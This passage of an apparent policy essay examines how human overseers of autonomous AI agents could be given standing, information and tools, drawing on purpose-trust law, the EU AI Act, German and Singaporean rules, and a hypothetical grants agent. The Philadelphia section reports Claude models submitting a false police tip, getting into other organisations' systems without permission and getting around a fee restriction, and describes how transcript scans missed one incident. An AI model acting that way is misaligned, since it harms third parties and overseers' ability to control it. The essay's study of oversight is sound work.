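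This also responds to Kolt's doubts about penalties. A penalty can deter an agent that does not care about money for its own sake, as long as the agent needs money to reach its goal. After a $500,000 penalty, Pellworth's agent could make ten fewer grants of the maximum size, so if its goal is to make grants, it would try to avoid the penalty.

But that penalty would come out of money set aside for accessibility software. A trustee who commits a breach can be made to compensate the trust with his own money, but an A-corp that holds only the grant has no other money to use. Pellworth would also still own the A-corp. If it could keep whatever the A-corp did not spend, it would gain if the agent did nothing, just as the niece inherits more if the chess library stays shut.

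*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes a structure closer to a purpose trust. An AI system would operate through a company restricted to a stated purpose, inside a holding company that humans control. The paper also cites Leibo and colleagues' term "orphan AI" for a system whose principal has disappeared. Pellworth's agent would become an orphan if the company closed while the agent could still use the bank account. For now, the agent's principal has full power to intervene but doesn't want to, and the people who control a holding company could lose interest in the same way.

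### Four conditions for effective oversight

A legal structure can identify who is responsible for an agent without making anyone good at overseeing it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main aim of oversight, and argues that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. These partly overlap with what an enforcer needs.

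| Condition | Meaning | Nearest requirement for an enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Powers and standing |
| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough about the situation, including what to do about a risk | Information |
| Self-control | The overseer can choose a course of action and carry it out | No close equivalent |
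| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to do the job properly | Independence, in part |

Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. They therefore summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

To have **causal power**, an overseer needs real options. Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that doesn't work a "pseudo-option", and so is any action that the overseer's workplace ignores. If Tranter can only send objections to an inbox that nobody reads, she has a pseudo-option.

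Standing is one kind of causal power, because it lets a person seek an order from somebody who can compel the operator. Sterz and colleagues define oversight as the supervision of a system, so their condition does not distinguish the power to stop a machine from the right to make a company act. The difference is important for Pellworth's scheme because Tranter could prevent bad grants by stopping the agent, but to get good ones made she would need some way to make Pellworth repair or replace it.

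**Epistemic access** is more demanding than a right to information, because the overseer must understand what the information means, though they don't need perfect knowledge. Tranter can hear that the add-on garbles speech, which an accountant with every payment record might never discover.

**Self-control.** An enforcer can be unfit for the role, but the statutes contain little about keeping a fit one alert. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles whose mind wanders because the job is so dull. The enforcer of a newspaper trust might review the accounts once a year, whereas Tranter might have to look at hundreds of sensible decisions to find a bad one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) relates the four conditions to the design of overseers' jobs and emphasises stimulating work and autonomy.

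**Fitting intentions.** Independence removes some of the reasons an overseer might do the job badly. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must hire the best candidates and also check an AI system's recommendations for unfairness, and who may neglect the checking for the sake of the hiring. But an overseer with no such conflict may still not care about doing the job well. Tranter used to work for Pellworth, which might make her reluctant to embarrass it, but she has a stronger interest in usable software than most outsiders do.

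Sterz and colleagues suggest that requiring overseers to explain themselves may make them more attentive, but having to file a report after every intervention could discourage them from intervening. If Tranter had to justify each grant she blocked but none that she let through, she would find it easier to let grants through.

Reducing risk is also too narrow an aim for a purpose like Pellworth's. If the agent gave $50,000 to each of forty harmless but useless add-ons, it would waste the whole budget without threatening anyone's safety or rights. An overseer who looked only for dangers might see nothing wrong, but one modelled on an enforcer would object because the money was for software that disabled people could use. Sterz and colleagues accept that oversight can have other aims, and their four conditions still work if the overseer's task is to protect a purpose.

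Naming an overseer who does not meet the conditions can do harm. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that an overseer can become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically prevent. If a journalist discovered the useless add-ons, Pellworth could blame Tranter, even if it had never shown her the agent's records or given her a way to stop a payment.

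## Standing: who may act, and who must

Suppose Joan Tranter tells the managers of Pellworth that its agent has paid $50,000 for an add-on that blind people cannot use, and asks them to change the test the agent relies on. If they thank her but do nothing, she can only write to them again, whereas the enforcer of a Jersey trust could apply to the Royal Court. Some laws and official guidelines already call for a person to oversee an AI system, but they deal mostly with that person's job inside the operator, and much less with what she can do when the operator ignores her.

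### Overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act calls the operator of an AI system its deployer. *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". *Article 14* requires these systems to be designed so that overseers can understand, override and stop them.

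Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as toys. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

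Even then, an overseer's authority under Article 26 will apply only inside the company. If a deployer has reason to think that a system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, the deployer must suspend its use and tell the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. The article gives the overseer no such duty and no special right to make the report herself, so she depends on her managers to pass on her warnings. The Act also preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources" for oversight, so the company can largely decide how far up those warnings go.

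An overseer can still complain as a member of the public. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a lawyers' commentary, the complainant apparently needs no specific interest or legal standing. This is wider than Bermuda's rule, under which a stranger to the trust must show sufficient interest. But the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* only requires the authority to take the complaint "into account". Unlike an enforcer who sues, who will get a judgment, the complainant has no stated right to a decision.

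Overseers who fear for their jobs have some protection. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide for whistleblowers that the EU's whistleblowing directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, volunteers and former workers. An employer who demotes or dismisses someone who has made a report must prove that the report was not the reason. National laws may take longer to cover AI Act breaches.

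The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* also lets people with a professional connection to certain AI providers report anonymously to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The office promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Pellworth's agent could spend its whole budget in a few minutes, long before that feedback was due.

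Tranter would gain little from any of this, even if Pellworth operated in the EU. A private scheme that funds software is probably not high-risk, and paying for a useless add-on doesn't break the Act. She could complain, but she would have no breach to report. Pellworth's main duty towards her would be to support her "AI literacy", meaning her understanding of AI. The EU weakened that duty in 2026, and deployers no longer have to ensure that anybody reaches a particular level.

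### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has gone further in defining an overseer's job, though only for driverless vehicles. In 2021 the German parliament amended the Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), to allow these vehicles in approved areas. Under the Act, each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a human who can switch off its self-driving function and approve unusual manoeuvres. If a fallen tree blocks the lane, for example, the vehicle might propose crossing a solid white line, and the supervisor decides whether it may.

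The Act requires the supervisor to respond when the vehicle signals a problem, to switch off the self-driving function when the vehicle indicates that this is necessary, and to contact the passengers if it makes an emergency stop. She doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly. The vehicle's keeper, the nearest equivalent of an AI agent's operator, must ensure that somebody performs these duties.

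The Federal Motor Transport Authority may ask the keeper for the supervisor's name and proof of her qualifications. It can also demand the vehicle's data, which must include a record of each time she intervened. The manufacturer must tell the authority immediately if it discovers tampering, but the Act does not list reporting to the authority among the supervisor's duties. If the keeper delays repairing a faulty sensor, the supervisor can switch off the self-driving function, but the Act gives her no channel of her own for reporting the keeper.

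This matters less for a shuttle bus than it would for Pellworth. A supervisor who stops a dangerous bus removes the immediate danger, and a keeper who wants fares must repair the bus. If Tranter stopped the grants agent, bad grants would end, but so would good ones, and Pellworth would save money.

### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published guidance specifically for AI agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The government launched the first version in January 2026 and has since updated it. The framework states that organisations and the humans who oversee agents "remain accountable for the agents' actions", and it suggests how to divide the work between senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity staff and users.

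All of these roles involve running or using the agent. Users should report bugs and other problems, but nobody on the list has the job of taking a complaint to an outside authority. According to Chan's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

The overseer might be a department rather than a particular person. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes advice to tie agents to a human user or a department that authorises their actions. A department can approve payments, but if Pellworth had named its "community team" as overseer, each member could have assumed a colleague was checking the grants. The EU rules require overseers to be people, but IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that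 companies often point to an organisation chart and assume this is enough.

### Three rules for an empty post

Trust law covers in more detail what happens when the overseer is gone. The Jersey, Cayman and Bermuda statutes suggest three different rules for AI agents. The Cayman and Bermuda rules would require an outside body that can give Pellworth orders, such as a regulator or an arbitrator.

| Rule | Tranter resigns | Tranter stays but stops checking | Pellworth ignores Tranter |
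|---|---|---|---|
| Jersey-style: the agent loses its authority if it has no overseer | Payments stop | Payments continue | She can stop payments by resigning |
| Cayman-style: the operator must seek a replacement | Payments continue while Pellworth asks the outside body to appoint someone | Payments continue unless Pellworth reports her | Only she can complain to the outside body |
| Bermuda-style: several people may act | Other people can complain | Other people can complain | She or other people can complain |

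**An agent could lose its authority when it has no overseer.** A Jersey purpose trust survives the death of its enforcer, but a rule for agents could be stricter, because software can keep checking that the overseer's post is filled. Pellworth's bank could give the agent a payment login that expires after thirty days unless Tranter renews it. If she died, the agent could still read applications but could not pay anybody once the login expired.

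Similarly, a German autonomous vehicle that loses its radio link to its technical supervisor must already stop in the safest place it can and turn on its hazard lights. IMDA also suggests blocking an agent's actions by default when its human supervisors can't be reached. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director could not approve an agent that could take unauthorised, irreversible actions without some way to limit and revoke its authority. An expiring login would revoke that authority even if everyone at Pellworth had forgotten about the agent.

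The check has to confirm that a person is there, though. A radio link can work with nobody at the other end, and a login that renewed automatically would have the same flaw. Even a login that requires Tranter to press a button shows only that she is alive and willing to press it. Pellworth might also replace her with a receptionist who renews the login every month but never looks at a grant.

This rule is most useful when the operator wants the agent to keep running. The managers of an online shop would soon find a new overseer if their sales agent stopped taking orders, but Pellworth's managers might be relieved if theirs stopped. They could let the scheme lapse without embarrassment by saying they could not find an overseer, and Pellworth would keep the unspent money. To remove that temptation, the company could agree from the start that if the post stays empty for ninety days, the remaining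 money will go to a named charity for blind people.

Some agents also do work that should not stop suddenly. An agent that books hospital appointments should probably keep the existing bookings and stop making new ones. Its operator would have to decide this before the agent started work, just as German law specifies in advance what a vehicle must do when its link fails.

**The operator must find a replacement.** Under a Cayman-style rule, the agent would keep working, which suits the hospital better. Pellworth would have to report the vacancy to the outside body and ask it to appoint someone, or face a penalty. The danger is that the agent would keep spending in the meantime. At four $50,000 grants a week, it would empty the account in under ten weeks.

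Pellworth would also be reporting its own lack of supervision. A Cayman trustee has a licence to protect, but a software company may have none, so it might rather pay a small fixed penalty than comply. The European Union has given the AI Office a stronger penalty for companies within its remit, which it can charge for every day a company disobeys an order. A daily penalty would give Pellworth a reason to hurry if somebody knew the post was empty. The bank could help if it had agreed to tell the outside body whenever Tranter's access lapsed.

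**Several people may act.** Bermuda lets four kinds of applicant go to court, but when its list is applied to an AI agent, two of them are Pellworth, the company that is ignoring Tranter. Pellworth corresponds to the settlor because it set the purpose, and to the trustee because it is legally responsible for the agent. The founder who championed the scheme would not count as the settlor, since the money was the company's.

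A Bermuda-style rule for agents therefore depends on people with sufficient interest. Blind people who installed the add-on should qualify, and so should an organisation that represents them. A developer whose application the agent rejected also has an interest, but might just want the money. The outside body could hear him if he argued that the agent was using a bad test, and refuse to if he argued only that his own software was better.

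These people would first have to know that the grants existed. Pellworth could publish the name of each project it funded, the agent's purpose and the address for complaints. A public body of last resort likewise cannot step in unless someone tells it that the post is empty. Making it wait until nobody else will act, as Bermuda does, would be too slow for an AI agent. It would be better to let the public body act as soon as a serious complaint has gone unanswered.

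A sensible operator could combine the three rules. If Tranter left, the agent could make only the payments it had already promised, Pellworth would have thirty days to ask for a replacement, and blind users could complain at any time. An expiring login might be enough for an agent that handles only small sums.

### One person or many

Cayman's rule that only enforcers may sue has advantages for an AI agent. Pellworth would know whose objections it had to answer, and Tranter could not assume that somebody else would object. The company would not face contradictory demands, for example from one group that wanted more screen readers and another that wanted more captioning tools. Nobody would argue over who had the right to complain, which was the advantage Heape saw in the Cayman system for the grandchildren's trust.

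The drawback is that oversight depends on Tranter alone. If she falls ill, loses interest or accepts a well-paid contract from Pellworth, nobody else can take her place without being appointed. An agent can do far more damage than a trustee while its overseer is away, so this weakness is more serious for an agent than for a trust whose enforcer reads the accounts once a year.

When people share the role and are allowed but not required to act, they may all choose not to, a problem Braun identified in the Scottish bill. A blind user who finds that the add-on garbles speech will probably uninstall it and do nothing more. She has lost only ten minutes and may never learn that a grant paid for the add-on.

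In German driverless vehicles, both the technical supervisor and the passengers can switch off the self-driving function at any time. Giving passengers this power is reasonable because they are in the vehicle, may notice smoke before the supervisor does, and will cause only a short delay if they are wrong. But if every applicant could halt Pellworth's agent, one disappointed developer could hold up everybody's grant. The right to complain can therefore be shared much more widely than the power to stop the agent.

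The best arrangement gives one person a duty to act and lets others act if she does not. A blind user could send her complaint to Tranter, who would have fourteen days to take it up or explain why not. After that, the user could go to the outside body herself. Tranter would remain clearly responsible, but she could no longer block a complaint by ignoring it.

A complaint should skip this step if it can't wait fourteen days, such as one about a payment due tomorrow, or if it alleges that Tranter is taking bribes. Pellworth's staff should also be free to complain externally right away. Koivula and Koch note that EU law already lets whistleblowers choose between internal and official external channels, or use both at once, without waiting for the employer to finish its inquiry.

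### Duty, blame and indemnity

Giving Tranter a duty also makes her easier to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and an overseer who takes the blame, like Fink's "liability sponge", protects the company and its technology.

Singapore's framework risks this by saying that overseers remain accountable while giving them no route past their own managers. The EU AI Act is fairer because it places its duties on the companies that build and deploy AI systems, not on individual overseers. But IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* predicts that if a system causes harm, it will still matter how closely the overseer followed the instructions.

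German law makes the supervisor's position easier in one respect. The keeper of a vehicle is strictly liable, according to a 2026 research paper for the Bundestag, the German parliament. A cyclist injured by a driverless bus can therefore claim from the keeper without proving that anybody was careless, and has less reason to look for a mistake by the supervisor. Blycha and colleagues say the question of whether every company that deploys an AI agent should be strictly liable for it is still open. They warn that companies may avoid agents altogether if they have no practical way to manage and insure the risk.

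That worry applies with more force to an individual. Nobody sensible would agree to oversee a $2 million agent if a bad month could cost her her house. But an overseer who can never get into trouble might stop paying attention. Tranter's liability should depend on what she could have done:

- If Pellworth never showed her the grants, she should not be liable for missing the add-on.
- If she found the problem and told Pellworth, but had nobody else to tell, the failure was Pellworth's.
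- If she could have complained to an outside body but kept quiet to please her old colleagues, she failed in her duty.
- If she had full access and didn't open the records for six months, she failed in her duty then too.

Even in the last two cases, Pellworth should have to replace the wasted money, because it ran the agent and chose the overseer. Tranter could lose her post and have to repay her fee. A claim against her for the full loss would make sense only if she had been dishonest.

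The Cayman statute, as Heape quotes it, protects enforcers in three ways as they perform their duties. They have a trustee's right to indemnity, so the trust fund normally covers the proper costs of doing the job. They may ask the court for an opinion, advice or directions, and they may ask it to relieve them of personal liability. These protections are subject to the terms of the enforcer's appointment, so a settlor can apparently reduce them.

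The indemnity is hard to copy without a separate trust fund. If Pellworth promised to cover Tranter's costs, she would have to send her lawyer's bill to the company she was complaining about, which might dispute it for a year or go bankrupt. Tranter would be safer if Pellworth deposited perhaps $100,000 with an independent law firm when the agent started work. The firm would pay her costs if she had complained honestly and on reasonable grounds, whether or not she won.

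The right to ask for advice may matter more to Tranter than the money. Suppose the agent is about to pay for a program that works well for blind people but only on an expensive phone, and she isn't sure whether the program counts as "free software that disabled people can use". Wrongly blocking the payment would hurt an honest developer, and Pellworth may blame her if she wrongly allows it. An arbitrator who could answer within two days would spare her from guessing, and Pellworth could not blame her for following the answer.

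Whistleblowing law may get an overseer her post back, with back pay, if her employer punishes her for making a report, but it does not generally pay for the report or settle whether she is right. One exception, mentioned by Koivula and Koch, is a Belgian public institute that helps whistleblowers with legal costs. The protection also covers only reports of certain breaches of EU law. If Pellworth dropped Tranter because she kept complaining about lawful but useless grants, Tranter would have to rely on her contract.

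## Information: what the overseer must see and can make use of

Joan Tranter can complain only about grants she knows about, and Pellworth never said what she may see. Statutes give enforcers some right to information, but a reluctant trustee can often dispute how far that right goes. An enforcer who sees everything may still miss a breach, and that is far more likely for someone overseeing software that acts thousands of times a day.

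### What an enforcer may ask to see

Under the Cayman statute, as Heape quotes it, an enforcer has an ordinary beneficiary's rights to learn the trust's terms, to receive information from the trustee, and to "inspect and take copies of trust documents". The beneficiaries of a STAR trust don't have these rights, according to Collas Crill's *Guide to Cayman Islands STAR Trusts*, so the enforcer may be the only outsider who can look at the accounts. But the enforcer's rights are subject to the terms of appointment, so a settlor can apparently appoint an enforcer who sees very little.

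The Guernsey bill that Heape analysed let an enforcer ask for full and accurate information about "the state and amount of the trust property". This wording covers how much the trust holds better than what the trustee is doing with it. The enforcer of Nora Finch's newspaper trust could learn the value of the shares without learning that an advertiser had chosen the editor.

A Guernsey trust's terms can narrow even this right. The enforcer may then ask the Royal Court for more information, but has to show that it is necessary or expedient for enforcing the trust, which can be hard to do without having seen it.

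Heape also noted that enforcers, unlike beneficiaries, have no common-law rights to information. Guernsey's courts have held that the common law, which judges have built up case by case, gives beneficiaries rights beyond those listed in legislation. The office of enforcer exists only by statute, so judges have had no chance to develop rights for it. A court might infer that someone with a duty to enforce a trust may see whatever the duty requires, but Heape thought this "a large implication to make" and wanted the statute to give enforcers all of a beneficiary's rights.

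The 2013 Bermuda decision on protectors that Smith cites shows how much stronger a beneficiary's position can be than an enforcer's. The trust deed had a clause restricting financial information, according to Law Journals' *In the matter of an application for information about a trust* (2015). The Chief Justice still ordered the trustees to give the information to a beneficiary with a 35 per cent interest. The protector, who was also the principal beneficiary, appealed and lost. In *In the matter of a trust*, the Court of Appeal for Bermuda relied on the court's power to make sure that trustees run private trusts lawfully. In Guernsey, a similar clause could shut out an enforcer unless the court stepped in.

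### The Bermuda ruling on confidential legal papers

In *Trustees 1–4 v Attorney General* (2014), the court had to decide whether a person who can enforce a purpose trust may also read its trustees' confidential legal papers. A man was suing the trustees on behalf of his late father's estate, and they had asked the court in separate proceedings whether they should defend his claim at the trusts' expense. Trustees who ask this must tell the judge about the weaknesses in their case, including any that proper inquiries would have revealed.

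In the Supreme Court of Bermuda's *Trustee 1 et al v Respondent 1 et al* (2014), the son argued that the trustees also had to hand over the documents behind what they told the judge. Mr Justice Hellman rejected this because information and documentation "are different words with different meanings". The trustees could generally set out the facts in a sworn statement, although the judge would expect to see their lawyers' advice. He did not want a request for guidance to turn into a small trial of the son's claim.

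The son did better with a rule that lets one side ask for any document that the other side mentions in a sworn statement. The purpose is to check that the document exists and that the statement describes it fairly. The difficulty is where to stop, since a statement may have an attachment that mentions a second document, which mentions a third. Hellman held that the rule does reach documents mentioned in attachments, but only if seeing them is necessary and not just helpful. (In his comment on the case, Robinson reports that the rule does not reach them at all, so even a specialist's summary can be wrong about what a document contains.)

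One draft document met this test, but the trustees said that it was privileged, or legally protected as confidential legal advice. In an ordinary trust, that argument rarely works against a beneficiary, because the trustees pay for advice out of the trust fund and hold it for the beneficiaries' benefit. The son's lawyer argued that the people who may enforce a purpose trust under section 12B are in a similar position. Hellman agreed and also accepted that the son had standing to enforce the trusts, so he ordered the trustees to produce the draft.

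On this reasoning, anyone with standing to enforce a purpose trust can generally see the advice that its trustees relied on. This makes sense for an enforcer, who may need to know whether the trustees ignored a warning from their own lawyers. Robinson disputed the son's standing and also objected that courts in England and Bermuda had long let trustees withhold this kind of evidence from an opponent. The Attorney General was a party to the case but did not appear.

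The son soon also asked for ten years of accounts from the companies that the trusts owned, to find out who had really benefited. In the Supreme Court of Bermuda's *Trustee 1 et al v The Attorney General et al* (2014), the judge refused because the request was disproportionately large, but he invited the trustees to explain any loans and expenses that family members had received. The son's lawyers also argued that standing gave him the same access to trust documents as a beneficiary, under the court's general power to supervise trusts. The trustees' lawyers replied that the court's power over a purpose trust comes only from section 12B, which excludes a beneficiary's wider rights. Heape had identified the same weakness in Guernsey six years earlier.

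The Court of Appeal also considered the litigation in 2014. Robinson (2015), in *Enforcement of purpose trusts in Bermuda*, looked at both decisions and concluded that "many questions remain unanswered", so Hellman's ruling is an uncertain guide to the law.

Permission to read a document is also different from permission to use it. In *Trustee N et al v AG et al* (2015), a case in the Supreme Court of Bermuda, the trustees of purpose trusts had given a person many documents under a confidentiality order. The documents revealed two other trusts that the person had never heard of. The order barred any use of the documents outside the existing proceedings, so the person had to ask the court for permission to rely on them in new claims.

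Tranter could face the same obstacle if Pellworth made her sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement. She might find a suspicious payment but be unable to mention it to anyone outside the company. Her terms of appointment should therefore name the people she may tell, including the outside body that hears complaints, her own lawyer and any expert she needs to consult.

### Records that Tranter could rely on

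Pellworth's weekly report to Tranter might state that the agent assessed 412 applications, funded six and achieved an average accessibility score of 97 per cent. These figures could all be accurate without showing that an add-on garbles speech, so Tranter needs to be able to open the record behind each one. Hellman's worry about endless requests applies less here, because Pellworth can give Tranter a read-only login to the agent's records at almost no cost. Pellworth would still have to protect applicants' personal details.

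Tranter needs the agent's purpose and limits in writing, along with every earlier version and its date. If Pellworth quietly replaced "software that disabled people can use" with "software that passes recognised accessibility tests", the add-on would look like a success. With both versions, she could see that Pellworth had changed the purpose and ask who approved the change.

Tranter also needs a record of the agent's actions that Pellworth cannot secretly alter. One common method is to calculate a short fingerprint from each log entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. If somebody later changes the entry for a March payment, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint after it. Pellworth could recalculate them all, so Tranter should receive the newest fingerprint every evening and keep it where Pellworth can't reach it. This protects only what the log already contains,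 so to find a payment that was never logged, she would have to compare the log with the bank's statement.

Once the relevant article applies, the EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Six months would be too short for a scheme like Pellworth's, where a year passed before anyone had reason to worry. The duty also falls on the company, and the article gives the overseer no express right to read the logs.

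A log is of limited use if nobody can tell which copy of the agent made each entry. In Arbel and colleagues' story about a home internet connection, investigators learn that an AI identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the illegal route, but nobody will admit to running it. A name that an agent gives itself proves very little. Arbel and colleagues compare the task of linking agents to people with the rules that make banks check who their customers are, and they do not expect voluntary schemes to be enough.

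Their digital certificates could help Tranter even without the new kind of company they propose. Pellworth could issue a separate certificate to each temporary copy of its agent, and the bank could reject any payment request that lacked one. Tranter might then discover that a single copy had approved every grant based on the automated test, and ask for that copy's other decisions. She could not tell from the certificate whether those decisions were good.

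Alan Chan, Kevin Wei and colleagues proposed a wider set of tools in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), including ways to tie an agent to a person or company, report incidents and undo an agent's actions. Most of these are shared systems that many companies would have to adopt. An operator can keep a good log on its own, but it cannot make other companies' agents identify themselves.

Tranter should hear about changes to the agent before they take effect. Suppose she has checked two hundred decisions and found them sensible, and Pellworth then moves the agent to a cheaper model. Those checks are weak evidence about the new model's decisions. The same applies if Pellworth gives the agent a new tool, such as the ability to email applicants. With a week's notice, she could have the new version assess fifty old applications and look at the ones where its answers differ from the original ones.

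### The false tip in Philadelphia

An incident in 2026 shows why an overseer should not depend on the operator to report what went wrong. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, was making up example tasks for Anthropic and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open cases. The model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might know something about a murder, according to the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

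The police first learned of the tip on 7 October, when Anthropic told them (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). That was 81 days after the tip was submitted. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip About* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police complained about going months without being told.

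Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after telling the police. The report sorts the behaviour the company had found into four categories. One of them, submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have, fits the Philadelphia tip. Others include running commands on a server through a basic software flaw and getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. The company assessed the real-world impact as minimal. It left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

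The account is unusually open for a company describing its own mistakes, and Anthropic notified every government agency involved. But Anthropic ran the model, searched the records, judged how serious the incidents were and decided when to tell people. The police could hardly have found out on their own, because the form appeared to come from a member of the public. If the model had been required to attach an identifier and a contact address to everything it submitted, the police could have called Anthropic in July.

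The 81 days cover both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to report it. A reporting deadline shortens only the second. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how long the first can take. It concerns four more serious cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did during a task. The scan missed a batch of transcripts that contained the fourth break-in, from January. Staff came across that batch in August while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

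Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those, and the search found no further cases as serious as the four. A person reading one transcript a minute, eight hours a day, every day, would need about 52 years to read the 9.2 million. Software has to do most of the reading at this scale, even though a reviewer built on the same model may share its blind spots. The missing batch was discovered because someone outside the company was going to look at the files.

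The system could automatically alert Tranter and Pellworth at the same moment if the bank rejected a payment, a recipient returned the money, or the agent tried to open a page it had no permission to use. Nobody at Pellworth would first have to decide that the event mattered. The useless add-on would not have produced an alert, because every step of that grant went smoothly, so Tranter would still have to look at ordinary decisions.

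### Recognising a mistake

People are poor at spotting rare problems. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping pictures of everyday objects, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Tranter would be looking for bad grants, which are rarer still and harder to recognise than tools.

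People also tend to follow a machine's suggestion when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch, Xue Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans on a standard scale, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

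Experience helped a lot, but even the experts got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Tranter could reduce this risk by trying a piece of software before looking at the agent's score for it. Once she has seen "97 per cent accessible", she may blame the garbled speech on her own computer.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Drawing on earlier evidence of this kind, he argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He thought the policies also did harm, because a human overseer makes a flawed algorithm look safe and lets the agency and the vendor avoid blame. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit both to public review.

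Green was writing before companies widely used AI agents, and mainly about software that advises an official who then decides. One reply is that oversight comes in different kinds. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux separates people who help make a decision from people who correct decisions afterwards, and suggests different improvements for each. Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and would design institutions on that assumption. Tranter corrects decisions afterwards. She doesn't have to approve each grant while an applicant waits, so she can take an afternoon to test one program properly.

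There is also evidence that the choice of person matters. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. But where people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either. This favours appointing somebody who is better than the agent at the thing it gets wrong. Tranter is better than an automated test at telling whether a blind person can use a program, but probably not at detecting a forged invoice.

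None of this provides the evidence Green demands. Pellworth would have to find out whether Tranter, with her particular records and workload, catches the agent's mistakes. It could ask someone she doesn't know to hide a few deliberately bad decisions among the ones she reviews. Airports test their security staff this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If Tranter found half of the planted mistakes, Pellworth would have a rough idea of how many real ones she was missing. The more frequent mistakes might also keep her more alert.

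### One catch in fifty days

Even a fairly alert overseer will catch very few harmful actions by checking a small random sample. Suppose Pellworth's agent takes 4,000 actions a day, counting every email, score and payment, and 0.1 per cent of them, or four a day, are harmful. A typical harmful action might be an email wrongly telling a developer that her software does not qualify.

Tranter reads 40 of the agent's actions a day, or 1 per cent. On average, 0.04 of those 40 are harmful. If she recognises half of the harmful actions she reads, she catches an average of 0.02 a day, or one every fifty days. In that time she reads 2,000 actions, and the agent takes 200 harmful ones. There is more than a one-in-three chance that she catches none of them in the first fifty days.

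| What Tranter reads each day | Harmful actions among them | Share she recognises | Average time between catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen at random | 0.04 | Half | 50 days |
| 40 chosen at random | 0.04 | All | 25 days |
| 80 chosen at random | 0.08 | Half | 25 days |
| 40 chosen from 80 that software has flagged | 1 | Half | 2 days |

Perfect attention would only halve the wait, as would reading twice as much. The last row assumes that software flags the 80 most suspicious actions each day and that half of all harmful actions are among them. Tranter would then catch 25 times as many harmful actions without reading more than before, so software like this would help her more than training in concentration.

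It would also leave two harmful actions a day among the 3,920 it did not flag. If Tranter read ten of those at random each day, she would catch one about every thirteen months. She should still read a few, since otherwise she would have little chance of learning what the software overlooks, but she can't rely on this to catch harmful actions.

The calculation may be too pessimistic because it treats every harmful action as a separate accident, and agents often repeat the same mistake. If Tranter found one developer whom the agent had wrongly rejected because of an error in its instructions, she could search the log for the same wording and find the others within minutes. That one discovery might expose most of the 200. This requires a searchable log, and it would not help with a one-off mistake such as an email that gave away an applicant's medical history.

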